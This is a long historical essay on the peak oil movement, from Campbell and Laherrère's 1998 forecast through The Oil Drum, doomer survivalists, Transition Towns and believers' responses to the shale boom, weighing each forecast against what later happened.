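Companies and governments reported about 1,020 billion barrels of reserves, enough for 43 years at the then-current rate of use. Campbell and Laherrère thought this figure was too high. In the late 1980s, six members of the OPEC oil cartel had added 287 billion barrels to their reported reserves without any large discoveries. OPEC let members with larger reserves export more, so members had a motive to exaggerate.

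Campbell and Laherrère also "backdated" revisions to reserves. If a company decided in 1990 that a field found in 1950 held more oil than it had thought, official figures counted the extra oil as new reserves in 1990, but the two geologists counted it as part of the 1950 discovery. By their count, discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s, and the world was using more than three times as much oil each year as it found.

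Backdating is a reasonable way to study oil discoveries, but it can make their decline look too steep. Companies have had decades to raise their estimates for old fields, while estimates for new fields may still grow. Oil & Gas Journal warns that leaving out this growth makes estimates of ultimate recovery too low.

Campbell and Laherrère estimated that 800 billion barrels had already been used, 850 billion remained in known fields and 150 billion were still to be found. Half the total is 900 billion, which the world would pass in about four years. They expected output of conventional oil, which flows from ordinary reservoirs without mining or fracturing, to start declining before 2010.

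They did not forecast the end of industrial society, and wrote that with enough preparation the change "need not be traumatic". They expected 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over the next 60 years, an average of nearly 12 billion a year, or about half the world's oil consumption at the time. But they doubted that the industry could increase this supply fast enough.

Oil cost only about $15 a barrel when the article appeared, so few people were worried about shortages. But Tom Whipple, who later wrote a newspaper column on peak oil, says in Resilience's *Interview with Tom Whipple* that the article first convinced him the problem was serious. Campbell later founded the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), which held its first conference in Sweden in 2002 and gained branches in several countries.

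### Deffeyes and Simmons

Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, recalls in *Hubbert's Peak* (2004) that he went home and said "Old Hubbert was right" after reading a one-sentence newspaper item. The item reported that the Texas Railroad Commission, which had long limited the state's oil output to support prices, was letting every well produce at full capacity. Deffeyes understood from this that Texas had no spare capacity left.

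Using the straight-line method, Deffeyes predicted that world output would peak on 24 November 2005, and later changed the date to 16 December. The exact day came from calculating when cumulative production would pass half of ultimate recovery. An error of only 1%, or 20 billion barrels, in his estimate of ultimate recovery would move that midpoint by more than four months.

Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, relied on engineering evidence instead of a curve. The Saudi government published little about its oil fields, so for *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) he read some 200 technical papers about them. He concluded that the fields were ageing and might soon decline. In *The decline of Saudi Arabian oil fields*, the Stanford geophysicist Claerbout (2005) summarises Simmons's view that the output of declining fields falls by about half every ten years, or about 7% a year.

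In 2005 Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Julian Simon's widow, Rita, took a share of Tierney's side of the bet. The average was about $71, so Simmons lost.

### The economists' reply

Economists objected that ultimate recovery (U) depends on future prices and inventions, which nobody can infer from a graph of past output. As Simon had argued about raw materials in general, high prices and new techniques add to the supply. Resilience's *A note on Hubbert's hypotheses and techniques* makes this objection even though peak oil writers were its main audience.

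Campbell and Laherrère attributed much of the apparent improvement in recovery to companies correcting estimates that had been too cautious. They also argued that high prices in the early 1980s had brought a great deal of exploration but few large discoveries. Both sides agreed that there was plenty of low-quality oil, and disagreed mainly about how quickly and cheaply the industry could produce it, which Hubbert's equation does not cover.

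A bell-shaped production curve can have causes other than depletion. Deming cites Pennsylvania's hard coal, whose output rose and fell much as Hubbert would have predicted. Output fell because people stopped wanting the coal, and a lot of it is still in the ground.

Other critics pointed to past false alarms. In *Hubbert's Peak*, Ryan answered Deffeyes by recalling that the US Geological Survey had warned of a shortage around 1910. Daniel Yergin, who chaired the consultancy Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), said this was the fifth time the world was supposedly running out of oil. Past false alarms are a good reason to be sceptical of a new warning, but they can't show that the latest calculation is wrong. Because oil is finite, anyone who kept relying on this argument would eventually be mistaken.

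### How The Oil Drum worked

Dave Summers, a mining engineer in Missouri, had begun blogging because technical errors in newspaper articles about oil irritated him. In the spring of 2005 he and Kyle Saunders, a political scientist at Colorado State University, started a website called The Oil Drum. Summers wrote as "Heading Out" and Saunders as "Prof. Goose". In Bit Tooth's *To Forbes* (2013), Summers recalls that readers questioned him so often that he soon gave a reference for almost every fact.

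The site grew quickly after Hurricane Rita hit the Gulf coast oil industry that September and a post drew more than 200 comments for the first time. The volunteers who wrote its articles included Gail Tverberg, an insurance actuary; Robert Rapier, a chemical engineer; and Stuart Staniford, who had a doctorate in physics and gave the straight-line method its usual name, "Hubbert linearization". The site had over 7,500 articles and 960,000 comments in eight years, according to its farewell post, reprinted in EHS Manager's *The Last Post of The Oil Drum (TOD) an internet energy phenomenon* (2013).

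The Oil Drum published long articles full of charts, and an editor known only as Leanan ran Drumbeat, a daily digest of energy news with an open discussion below it. *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum* (Rembrandt 2013), the notice that the site would close, says that the articles and Drumbeat often pulled readers in opposite directions. Many people came mainly for the discussion. One reader commented below the notice, "From my point of view the comments were the site".

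Regular readers of The Oil Drum had their own jokes, such as asking "Are we smarter than yeast?", because yeast in a vat multiplies until it runs out of sugar or poisons itself with alcohol. Some readers changed their lives. One engineer learned enough to move into the oil industry without a pay cut, and another reader left for a community that used no fossil fuels. These stories come from farewells written by people who were probably the most devoted readers, so they don't show how the site affected most visitors.

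Pseudonyms let people in the industry speak more freely, but made their expertise hard to verify. Qole's *Is Saudi Arabia Running Out of Oil?* (2007) said that most commenters seemed to be industry experts, but nobody could confirm this. This mattered less for arguments that used public data, because readers could redo the calculations themselves.

The Oil Drum had doomers, but people who wrote for it usually had to defend their charts. Discussion on other sites was looser. *A Farewell To The Oil Drum* (Big Gav, 2013) describes older online groups such as "Running On Empty" and "Alas Babylon" as lively but "wildly pessimistic". PeakOil.com, which began shortly before The Oil Drum, combined news with message boards known for talk of survival. A commenter on *Saudi oil production cuts*, an economist's post on Econbrowser about falling Saudi output, mentioned those boards and joked about getting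 to work on a survival shelter and vegetable garden.

### Saudi fields and oil exports

The site's best-known work was on Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, the world's largest oil field. Engineers there pump water in below the oil to push it up towards the wells. Staniford used diagrams from technical papers to work out how high the water had risen in different places and years, and concluded that the northern part of the field was in decline. In Econbrowser's *Northern Ghawar is in decline* (2007), James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, praised this as a very careful investigation.

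Staniford went further and argued that oil production was declining across Saudi Arabia. Output had fallen by 8% in 2006 despite high oil prices, and the number of drilling rigs had doubled since 2004. A country that was deliberately cutting output would not seem to need so many rigs. According to Outside the Beltway's *Are the Saudis running out of oil?*, he wrote in March 2007 that the decline was unlikely to stop and might accelerate.

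Euan Mearns, another contributor, disagreed in articles on the site. Staniford offered to bet $1,000, and later $2,000, but Mearns complained that Staniford's terms were too demanding. A commenter on Econbrowser's *More speculation about Saudi Arabia* used Staniford's charts to argue that the Saudis were simply following their OPEC quota. By the summer of 2008 Saudi Arabia was again producing about as much as in 2005. Staniford may have been right about northern Ghawar, but he was wrong to expect national output to keep falling.

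Brown and Khebab studied exports, which can shrink much faster than production. They imagined a country that produces 2 million barrels a day and uses 1 million. If its output falls by 25% and its own use rises by 10%, its exports drop from 1 million barrels a day to 0.4 million, a 60% decline.

This was a useful point that forecasts of total output left out. They then applied it to Saudi Arabia, Russia, Norway and Iran, and predicted that these countries' combined output would halve by 2028 and their exports would fall by at least 75% over two decades. By 2023, Saudi Arabia's own oil use had roughly doubled, but the four countries' combined output was slightly higher than in 2004. The arithmetic was sound, but the production curve they had assumed was wrong.

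### What openness corrected, and what it missed

Some of the sharpest criticism of the straight-line method came from people close to the site. Mobjectivist's *Hubbert Linearization* (2005) showed that almost any roughly symmetrical peak produces a nearly straight line around its top, so a good fit does not confirm the logistic equation. Rapier also advised people to stop treating the method as proof.

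The line can mislead even in a simple case. Suppose output stays at 25 billion barrels a year while Q rises from 800 to 1,000 billion. P/Q falls from 3.125% to 2.5% only because Q is growing. A line through those two points reaches zero at 1,800 billion barrels, very close to the estimates of the time, although the example assumes no limit on how much oil there is.

In *In Defense of the Hubbert Linearization Method*, Brown and Khebab (2007) replied that critics were applying the method too early in a region's history. They listed Russia as a success and took the slowing growth of its oil output as a sign that output was returning to the curve, but Russia produced more oil in 2019 than in 2007. They also wrote that the most common response to their work was "simply denial". Explaining doubt this way gave them less reason to ask whether the doubters knew something they did not.

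Open debate corrected figures and methods better than it changed which questions people asked. Big Gav, who wrote for the site for more than three years, lists four ways to cope with a peak in conventional oil: find more of it, produce unconventional oil, use oil more efficiently, or switch to something else. In his view, peak oil analysts concentrated on the first and gave the others little attention. Brown and Khebab did consider unconventional oil, but predicted that it would only slow the decline in world output. Shale drilling later showed how much their forecast depended on that assumption.

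A shared interest in geology probably explains part of this neglect. Someone who can estimate the water level in a Saudi reservoir has no special knowledge of how quickly drillers in North Dakota will cut their costs. People who expected high prices to bring out new oil also had less reason to join a peak oil site, and those who commented disagreed with most of the regulars.

### The press and the price of oil

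The Oil Drum gained a following well beyond committed believers. Finance and economics blogs took up its Saudi analysis, and Resource Insights (2006) asked, mostly in earnest, whether consultancies like CERA could compete with free work that anyone could check. A reporter quoted in Kloor's *The Peak Oil "Crush"* (2011) said that many science journalists became infatuated with peak oil and later broke up with it. The subject appealed to them because it involved numbers and geology.

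Rising prices did more than any article to make the forecast believable. Brown and Khebab noted that oil had averaged $38 a barrel in the twenty months before May 2005 and about $62 since then, while output had fallen slightly. They called this key evidence that the decline was involuntary. Yergin had dismissed fears of an imminent shortage in a July 2005 article, quoted by Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013). He expected the world's capacity to grow from 85 to 101 million barrels a day by 2010, but it grew by less than half that much.

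On 11 July 2008 oil reached $147.27 a barrel, nearly ten times its price when Campbell and Laherrère published their article. Many peak oil believers took this as confirmation. They had some reason to, because world crude output had hardly grown for more than three years even though prices gave producers a strong incentive to pump more.

But economists would also expect a price spike when demand grows faster than companies can open new fields. China and other developing countries were using much more oil, and a large project can take a decade to start producing, so the high prices that began in 2004 could not have brought much new oil by 2008. In December, with the world in recession, oil cost less than $40 a barrel, although the amount of oil underground had barely changed since July.

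## Preparing for life after oil: doomers and Transition Towns, 2004 to 2012

In the 2000s, some people who expected oil production to peak bought land or learned to slaughter pigs. They also relied on claims about food, substitutes for oil and government that went well beyond the geologists' curves. Some prepared alone for a collapse. Others, especially in Britain, tried to prepare their whole town to use much less energy, and many of them thought this would make life there better.

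### From a production curve to a changed life

In Peak Oil Debunked's *307. CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006), a former doomer describes a dinner-table argument about whether renewable energy could power the United States. The writer thought it could not, went online to prove it, and found Life After the Oil Crash, a website run by a young Californian named Matt Savinar. "It knocked me out of my chair," the writer recalled.

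Savinar was a newly qualified lawyer who had once wanted to own a Hummer. Salon's *The oil is going, the oil is going!* (2006) reported that his site had about 6,000 visitors a day. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, quoted the site in the House of Representatives, and a billionaire who read it every day kept $500 million in cash in case Savinar was right.

Savinar thought oil output would probably peak between 2004 and 2010 while demand kept growing. American agriculture and food distribution used about ten calories of fossil fuel for each calorie of food, so he expected expensive oil to raise food prices and then cause famine. He thought solar panels and wind turbines could not help for long, because making them required oil. He expected the world's population to fall below 500 million within a century.

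The argument about food was weak. Most of the energy counted in the ten-calorie figure goes into processing, packaging, refrigeration and cooking, and much of it comes from gas and coal. Farms used only about 2% of America's energy. A government short of oil could have given farmers and food lorries priority, as governments did in the Second World War.

Savinar also relied on "net energy". If a barrel's worth of energy spent on drilling and refining yields E barrels, the share left over for everyone else is

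1 − 1/E

He believed that E had fallen from 30 to 5 by the 1990s and would reach 1 within a few years, when oil would stop being a source of energy. By this formula, the fall from 30 to 5 reduces the share left over only from 97% to 80%. His forecast therefore depended on the drop from 5 to 1, which did not happen.

### What the doomers expected

The best-known account of the collapse came from James Howard Kunstler, a critic of American suburbs who had also expected serious trouble from Y2K. In *The Long Emergency* (2005), he wrote that 2005 was likely to be the peak year. He expected suburbs to fail first because nobody could live in them without driving. Chain stores would lose their distant suppliers, and farms would run short of fuel and fertiliser, so people would have to grow food locally and largely by hand. Formerly middle-class people might end up working for landowners in return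 for food and protection, and might seize the land if treated badly.

Kunstler expected Arizona and Nevada to lose much of their population and New England to do better. Arizona has since gained well over a million people, but he put few dates on these forecasts, so much of what he predicted remains hard to test. He also reported that American natural gas output was falling by 5% a year and might soon fall much faster. Output began to rise soon afterwards and had roughly doubled by 2023.

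Dmitry Orlov, an engineer born in Leningrad, had watched the Soviet Union's collapse on visits from America. In *The five stages of collapse*, published by Resilience in 2008, he expected banks to fail first, wiping out savings. Then money would lose its value and shops would empty. The government would lose its authority next, and charities and local leaders would take over until they too ran out of resources. In the last stage, families would break up and compete for food.

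Orlov did not think every collapse had to go that far. He argued that Russia had stopped just past the third stage, partly because Soviet citizens did not depend on markets for housing and other necessities. He thought resisting the first two stages was a waste of energy and advised people to concentrate on stopping the third or fourth.

He published this seven months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, so his first stage looked prescient. But he expected the government's rescue of the banks to lead to hyperinflation and a breakdown of trade. American inflation instead averaged less than 2% a year over the next decade. Oil hardly appears in his five stages, so someone who accepted them could go on expecting collapse whatever happened to oil production.

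Other believers, such as John Michael Greer, expected a slower and uneven decline lasting several lifetimes. Greer later looked back on the movement in Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed*. Toby Hemenway, who taught permaculture, the design of farms and settlements on the model of natural ecosystems, accepted that oil would peak. But he thought that talk of doom put off many people who might otherwise have given up their SUVs. In *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (2010), he noted that many people in the movement disliked the word "doomer", but admitted that "a lot of us do have an apocalyptic bent". A visitor to the Petrocollapse conference in New York made a similar complaint in Resilience's *Peak freaks*, and suspected that the organisers had no interest in bus lanes or any other policy.

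### Land, food and family

Kathleen Breault, a 50-year-old midwife in New York State, was "panic-stricken" after hearing an author speak about oil, according to the May 2008 Associated Press report *energy fears looming survivalists prepare*. She halved her driving, got rid of her credit cards and television, began relying on a wood stove and switched to local food. In Idaho, a woman who gave her name only as Lynn-Marie had planted about 40 trees with her husband on seven and a half acres, and they had learned to raise and slaughter pigs. Her husband was training as a herbalist in case medicines ran out. Lynn-Marie thought violence in the cities might increase as early as 2012, and imagined having to decide whether to turn hungry people away.

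Some of these preparations depended on secrecy. Lynn-Marie hid the location of her farm because a well-stocked homestead would attract the crowds she feared. In Resilience's *Are cities sustainable in a post-peak oil world?*, Hemenway described visiting a remote homestead and wondering how anyone would reach it without petrol and whether one family could produce most of what it needed. He had once moved to the country believing that rural people used fewer resources, but changed his mind after he returned to the city.

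### Schneider-Mayerson's study

Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of American culture, made the most detailed study of these believers, whom he called "peakists". He ran one survey with 1,000 respondents and another with 600, interviewed believers, read their forums and novels, and attended a 2009 peak oil conference in Denver. He recruited much of his survey sample through the blogs of Kunstler and Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who wrote as "Peak Shrink". Geologists who expected only a fall in oil output were less likely to read either blog, so the sample probably overrepresents believers who expected collapse.

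Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*, estimated that between 2005 and 2010 more than 200,000 Americans came to expect the imminent collapse of industrial society. *Peak Oil*, from Yale-NUS College, where he later taught, puts the number at over 100,000. Both numbers are rough because the movement had no membership list. Even the higher one is about one American in 1,500.

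Between 75 and 80% of the respondents were men, and about 90% were white. Most were middle-aged and well educated. According to Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson “Peak Oil Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture”*, 29% called themselves liberal, 27% very liberal and only 7% conservative. In a national poll from January 2010, described in Resilience's *Peak oil perceptions*, 21% of Americans called themselves liberal and 33% conservative.

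About three-quarters of the people in that poll also thought oil prices were likely to triple within five years. Five years later, oil cost less than it had at the time of the poll. Fear of expensive oil was thus common, but few people expected it to end civilisation.

Many believers said that learning about peak oil had come as a shock and changed how they saw everything, which Schneider-Mayerson compared to religious conversion. Alice Friedemann, who runs Energy Skeptic and had belonged to the movement since 2000, thought this comparison made a scientific argument sound like a cult. She also disliked the word "peakist", which she likened to creationists' use of "Darwinist". The comparison may describe the experience well, but it is little help in judging the forecast. A patient told of a serious illness may also be shocked and change how they live, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

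Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had stockpiled goods, 53% drove less, 32% had bought a more efficient car and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11% had done nothing, according to Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), a review of his book by a fellow believer, Frank Kaminski. Stockpiling is poor evidence of strong belief, since more than a third of Americans planned to do it for Y2K in 1999, though far fewer expected major problems. Changing occupation is better evidence because it requires a much greater sacrifice.

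Believing the forecast also strained families. Twenty-six respondents had left a partner because of their beliefs. Bello (2021), in *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil. Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture*, reports that half of those 26 had never met another believer in person. Many others stopped mentioning the subject at home or at work after relatives and colleagues called them "kooks" or "whackjobs". McMahon told such people that their distress was a sign of good mental health. This probably comforted them, and distress is a reasonable response to believing the forecast. But she also treated blind trust in human ingenuity as a sign of illness, which gave them less reason to listen to optimists.

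### Why so few turned to politics

In *Peak Oil* (2015), Schneider-Mayerson asked why such a left-wing group did so little politically. He argued that Americans of all parties had come to see themselves as individuals responsible for their own safety, and that the internet reinforced this. More than half the believers had never met another believer in person. They used the forums mostly for information and comfort, and more than a third agreed that most responses to peak oil were "a form of survivalism".

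Schneider-Mayerson (2013) also argued, in *Disaster Movies and the 'Peak Oil' Movement*, that Hollywood had taught believers to expect sudden collapse and to be fatalistic about it. In his survey, 78% of respondents had seen *Independence Day* and 75% had seen *Mad Max*. But *Independence Day* was the biggest hit of 1996, and without figures for similar people who did not expect collapse, these percentages can't show that films made a difference. His better evidence is that many respondents said such films had influenced how they imagined the future. Kaminski replied that films may have shaped how believers pictured collapse, but that they expected it because of the evidence about oil.

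Friedemann thought the book neglected the movement's scientists in favour of writers like Kunstler. She said it also ignored local meet-up groups, the task forces in San Francisco, Portland and other cities, and the Congressional Peak Oil Caucus, which Bartlett founded in 2005 with the Democrat Tom Udall. By contrast, PS_RalphW, a member of a British forum, wrote in *New book on peak oilers* that the book described online discussion fairly well but invented a social movement around it.

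A few dozen determined people could evidently get a city government to listen to their concerns about peak oil. In February 2006 a Salon reporter attended a potluck dinner where about 20 members of a San Francisco group discussed their lobbying of the city's Board of Supervisors. Their request for a hearing had died in committee the year before. "They looked at us and smiled," one member said of the supervisors' staff, and another added that most had not even smiled. In April the board passed a resolution on peak oil, and the city later appointed a task force. Portland's task force recommended in 2007 that the city halve its use of oil and gas within 25 years.

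But Friedemann's explanation partly supports Schneider-Mayerson. She wrote that there was no mass movement because there was no solution, and that most people who came to the Oakland meet-ups never returned. She had told Salon that society would go back to the thirteenth century "at some point". People who believe this have little reason to lobby, regardless of which films they have seen. Schneider-Mayerson's figures are a better guide to most believers than the task forces are, but fatalism about oil seems to explain the lack of a mass movement at least as well as the internet does.

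### Kinsale and Totnes

Britain is a useful comparison because people there read the same websites and watched the same films. Rob Hopkins, an English permaculture teacher, learned about peak oil in 2004 while working at a college in Kinsale, a small town in the south of Ireland. He showed his students *The End of Suburbia*, a documentary that had convinced many Americans about peak oil, and invited the geologist Colin Campbell to speak. The class then drew up a plan for Kinsale to live with much less oil by 2021, which the town council backed in 2005. Hopkins moved to Totnes, a market town of about 8,000 people in south-west England, and in 2006 he and others launched Transition Town Totnes.

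They called such a document an "energy descent plan". To write one, residents first find out how much energy the town uses and where its food, heat and jobs come from. Groups working on topics such as food, transport and housing each describe the town they would like in 15 or 20 years, when it uses far less energy. They then work backwards to set a date for each step. If a group wants local growers to supply a third of the town's vegetables by 2021, for example, it may need land by 2015 and trained growers by 2012, so it should start looking for plots right away. Finally, the groups combine their timetables, settle any conflicts, and publish a draft for other residents to criticise.

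Hopkins's *The Transition Handbook* (2008) set out twelve steps, the last of which was to write the plan. Before that, groups would seek publicity, hold a public launch, start visible projects such as gardens, and teach skills like growing food. They would also interview older residents who remembered living with less oil. This order was sensible because few groups ever finished a plan, and those that gave up still had the projects they had started. Totnes published its plan in 2010.

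Residents planned on the assumption that energy would become scarce, so the method did not test that forecast. People in Kinsale could still buy fuel for their cars in 2021.

### Local money, growth and what lasted

In 2007 Totnes began printing its own pound notes. Only local businesses accepted them, so a shopkeeper who took one had a reason to spend it with another local business. Lewes, Brixton and Bristol later issued their own. These currencies could do little to make a town self-sufficient, because a baker still needed sterling to buy flour from elsewhere. The Totnes pound was withdrawn in 2019, when people were using much less cash.

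By 2013 about 1,100 groups in more than 40 countries had registered with the Transition Network, the movement's central charity. Fewer than half had official status, and some registered groups were probably no more than a few people and a web page. Giuseppe Feola and Richard Nunes surveyed 276 groups and found that members judged success largely by social ties and a sense of being able to act, as well as by environmental results. Groups that had dissolved were less likely to answer, so such a survey makes Transition look more durable than it was.

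Members resembled the American believers in some ways. Studies of British groups found their members mostly white, middle-class and well educated, even in mixed areas such as Tooting in south London. Transition did poorly in the United States, as Friedemann conceded. This fits Schneider-Mayerson's view that American individualism mattered, and counts against the idea that the internet or disaster films were enough to keep people apart.

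Meeting in person did not necessarily make people political. Bettini and Karaliotas (2013), in *Exploring the limits of peak oil*, argued that Transition and similar movements presented political choices about energy as fixed by natural limits. The environmentalist Lorna Salzman complained that Transition left out government, but a supporter denied this in a reply on Resilience. In his handbook, Hopkins told groups to build links with their local council, but a council cannot set fuel taxes or build a national railway.

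One of the most practical projects in Totnes was Transition Streets, in which neighbours met in small groups to reduce their energy, water and food bills. Nearly 500 households took part, and the organisers estimated from what participants reported doing that each household saved about £570 a year. In an evaluation by Helen Beetham, participants particularly valued getting to know their neighbours.

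### What was worth doing anyway

Doomers and Transition groups both expected less oil, but disagreed about what other people would do. Lynn-Marie saw hungry strangers as a threat, while Hopkins saw neighbours as the main resource. If a shortage had come, his approach would probably have worked better in a place like Totnes, which is surrounded by farmland, than in a city. Friedemann used an estimate that feeding one vegetarian takes 4,000 square feet of land. At that rate, Oakland's 400,000 people would need about 57 square miles, slightly more than the city's land area. But cities imported food by rail and ship long before they had lorries, so a city that could not grow enough food would not necessarily starve.

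The preparations can also be judged on the assumption that the forecast was wrong. Let p be the chance of collapse, B the benefit of a preparation if collapse comes, b its benefit if it does not, and c its cost. The preparation is worthwhile if

pB + (1 − p)b > c

Driving less can pass this test even when p is zero. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon and pays $3.50 a gallon saves about $1,050 a year by driving half as much. Insulating a house or sharing tools with neighbours may also pay for itself.

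By contrast, if giving up a career costs someone $500,000 in lost earnings, would be worth $2 million to them in a collapse, and has no other benefit, it is worthwhile only when the chance of collapse is above 25%. Some people did enjoy farming more than their old jobs, so the other benefit, b, was not always zero. Breault lost 70 pounds on her diet of local food. She also pointed out that a midwife would always have work, because women would go on having babies.

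## How peak oil believers explained the shale boom, 2008 to 2026

American oil production had mostly been falling since 1970, and few peak oil writers in 2008 expected it to recover. It then rose from about 5 million barrels a day to 13.7 million in 2025. People who had planned their lives around a decline had to decide what this growth meant.

### How drillers got oil out of shale

Oil in an ordinary reservoir flows to a well through connected pores in the rock. In shale and similar rock, the pores are so small and poorly connected that a vertical well collects very little. Drillers got around this by turning the well sideways and running it for a mile or more along the oil-bearing layer. They then pumped in water at high pressure to crack the rock, along with sand to hold the cracks open. Neither technique was new, but the early shale wells made no money. Bob Fryklund of S&P Global, quoted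 in World Oil's *URTeC 2026* (2026), called them "science experiments". High oil prices after 2004 gave companies a reason to keep experimenting.

A shale well drains only the rock near its cracks, so its output drops quickly. The average well lost 72% of its output in the first year, according to a 2014 column on peak oil in the Falls Church News-Press. At that rate, a company with ten new wells producing 1,000 barrels a day each would be down to a total of 2,800 barrels a day a year later and would need about seven more wells to restore its original output, a cycle sceptics called a treadmill.

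By October 2014 the United States was producing 8.9 million barrels a day, and world supply exceeded demand. OPEC decided not to cut its output. The price of oil fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to less than $30 in January 2016. Many shale companies went bankrupt and American output dipped, but the survivors cut costs, and by 2018 production was well above the 1970 record.

The Weekly Sift's blog post *Peak Oil? Maybe Not* (2012) gives a plausible explanation for why nothing like the shale boom followed the American peak in 1970. At that time, oil companies could take their old techniques to other countries, which was easier than inventing new ones. Invention became worthwhile when fewer easy places were left. If this is right, Hubbert's success in predicting the American peak was a poor guide to what would happen when the whole world ran short of easy oil.

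### Admitting the mistake

George Monbiot, a British environmental columnist, had warned about peak oil for years. In July 2012 he wrote in The Guardian that some believers had made vague predictions and others specific ones, and that "in all cases we were wrong". He changed his mind after reading a Harvard report in which Leonardo Maugeri, an oil executive, forecast a new oil boom.

Monbiot now had the opposite worry, that there was "enough oil in the ground to deep-fry the lot of us". Depletion would have forced people to burn less oil whatever they thought about the climate. Without it, somebody had to persuade governments and companies to leave oil in the ground. Ehrlich also turned to climate change, but he insisted he had been right about the danger of famine. Monbiot's change of subject is easier to respect because he first admitted that the peak oil forecast was wrong.

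Two of The Oil Drum's best-known analysts changed their minds in 2013. Euan Mearns listed three or four "nails in the coffin" of peak oil, and Stuart Staniford said the data had settled the question, as James Hamilton relates in Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come*. Mearns no longer believed that output must fall, but he still assumed that the remaining oil would stay expensive to produce. He therefore expected oil to cost between $100 and $150 a barrel, perhaps for decades, but the price stayed in that range for only about another year.

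### Conventional oil and high prices

Other believers said they had only ever meant conventional oil. Jeffrey Brown, the Texas geologist who had defended the straight-line method, made this case in long comments under Hamilton's articles. He wanted to leave out condensate, a very light liquid that comes up with natural gas. He thought world output of heavier crude had probably not grown between 2005 and 2012, although the oil price had risen from $55 to about $112.

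Hamilton's own figures partly support him. World production of all liquid fuels rose by 4.8 million barrels a day over those years, but crude oil and condensate accounted for only 2 million of that. About a third of the increase came from natural gas liquids such as propane and ethane, which most cars cannot run on. Without American tight oil and Canadian oil sands, world crude production would have been lower in 2012 than in 2005.

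Campbell and Laherrère could limit their claim to conventional oil without retreating, since their 1998 forecast was explicitly about conventional oil. That defence works less well for Kunstler and Savinar. They had predicted a collapse, which required the total oil supply to fall, because a lorry runs equally well on diesel made from Canadian oil sands. Brown was also too pessimistic about the United States. He described its production since 1970 as an "undulating decline" and suspected that the recovery would not reach the 9 million barrels a day of 1985, but it did so within two years.

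Richard Heinberg, who had discovered Ehrlich on television as a teenager, thought high prices had vindicated the movement. In his 2012 essay *Peak Denial*, he complained that people remembered the pessimists' failed forecasts but forgot the optimists'. Around 1998, he wrote, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and two American government agencies expected the world to produce 120 million barrels of oil a day by 2020, at a steady $20 a barrel. In 2004, Yergin expected oil to stay at $40 for 15 years.

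Hamilton's *The death of peak oil*, on Econbrowser, similarly compared Boone Pickens, a Texas oil investor, with Yergin, who had expected a large surplus of capacity. In May 2005 Pickens said the world could not produce more than 84 million barrels a day, but by December 2012 it was producing 89.3 million. He also predicted that oil would reach $60 a barrel by the end of 2005, and it did so in only two months. Hamilton thought an objective observer would find Pickens closer to the truth than Yergin.

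The complaint about the optimists is fair. In 2004, peak oil believers were a better guide to oil prices over the next few years than most official forecasters. But if high prices confirm a forecast, low prices have to count against it. When oil became cheaper in June 2012, Heinberg attributed it to a weakening world economy. That explanation doesn't work for 2015, when oil was much cheaper and people were using more of it.

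Heinberg admitted that some of the forecasts had been premature, and that believers should have expected high prices to bring lower-quality oil into production. He recalled that Jeremy Gilbert, BP's former chief petroleum engineer, had told one of the movement's own conferences that companies could now work fields that had once been too difficult.

He also argued that the energy left over after drilling and refining was "probably already declining", even if the number of barrels was still growing. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that in 2005 producers got back 20 units of energy for each unit they used. By the net energy formula applied earlier to Savinar's forecast, 95% of the energy was left over. World production of liquid fuels grew by about 5% between then and the end of 2012, so the leftover energy would have fallen only if that share had dropped below 91%. The average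 return on all the world's oil, including old fields in Saudi Arabia, would have had to fall from 20 to less than 11 in under eight years. Some of the growth was in fuels with less energy per barrel, which supports Heinberg's argument slightly, but he gave no figures to show a drop that large.

### Postponing the decline

The Post Carbon Institute, the American non-profit where Heinberg worked, accepted that the boom was real but argued that it would be short. It reasoned that companies drill the best spots first, so later wells cost just as much but produce less, and companies have to drill faster and faster to maintain output until drilling is no longer profitable. In its 2014 study *Drilling Deeper*, the institute forecast that the Bakken field in North Dakota and the Eagle Ford in Texas, which together supplied more than 60% of American shale oil, would peak around 2017. It expected overall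 shale oil production to be falling rapidly by 2020.

The institute forecast those two fields well. The Eagle Ford peaked in 2015 and the Bakken in 2019. Its national forecast was wrong, mainly because of the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, which now produces about half of American crude. Companies there drilled longer wells, fractured them more intensively and kept finding more layers worth drilling. According to Bob Brackett, an analyst at Bernstein quoted in World Oil, estimates of the Permian's resources grew three and a half times between 2000 and 2018.

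The institute had written its study to show that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was too optimistic. In fact both were too pessimistic.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EIA, 2013 | Tight oil peaks in 2020 at about 2.8 million barrels a day | About 7.7 million in 2019 |
| Mearns, 2013 | Oil stays at $100 to $150, perhaps for decades | Under $30 in January 2016 |
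| EIA, 2014 | American output tops out at 9.6 million barrels a day in 2019 | About 12.3 million in 2019 |
| Post Carbon Institute, 2014 | Shale oil falling rapidly by 2020 | Fell in the 2020 pandemic, then reached new records |

Geologists and government forecasters both found it hard to predict how quickly drillers would improve. The government's forecasters had no stake in peak oil, so a desire to be proved right can't be the whole reason the institute was wrong. The institute deserves some credit for naming fields and dates, because anyone can now check them.

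### Why The Oil Drum closed

On 3 July 2013 The Oil Drum announced that its four board members had unanimously decided to stop publishing at the end of the month and turn the site into an archive. They said that too few people were writing for it, that their efforts to find more good articles had failed, and that it was expensive to run. Critics of peak oil said the site was closing because shale had proved it wrong.

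Many readers did not accept the board's reasons either. One joked that the site's output had followed an unmistakable Hubbert curve. Readers offered money, free hosting and articles from other blogs. Another reader noticed that the managers kept deflecting these offers, concluded that a small group of people were simply tired after eight years, and asked why they would not hand the site over to someone else.

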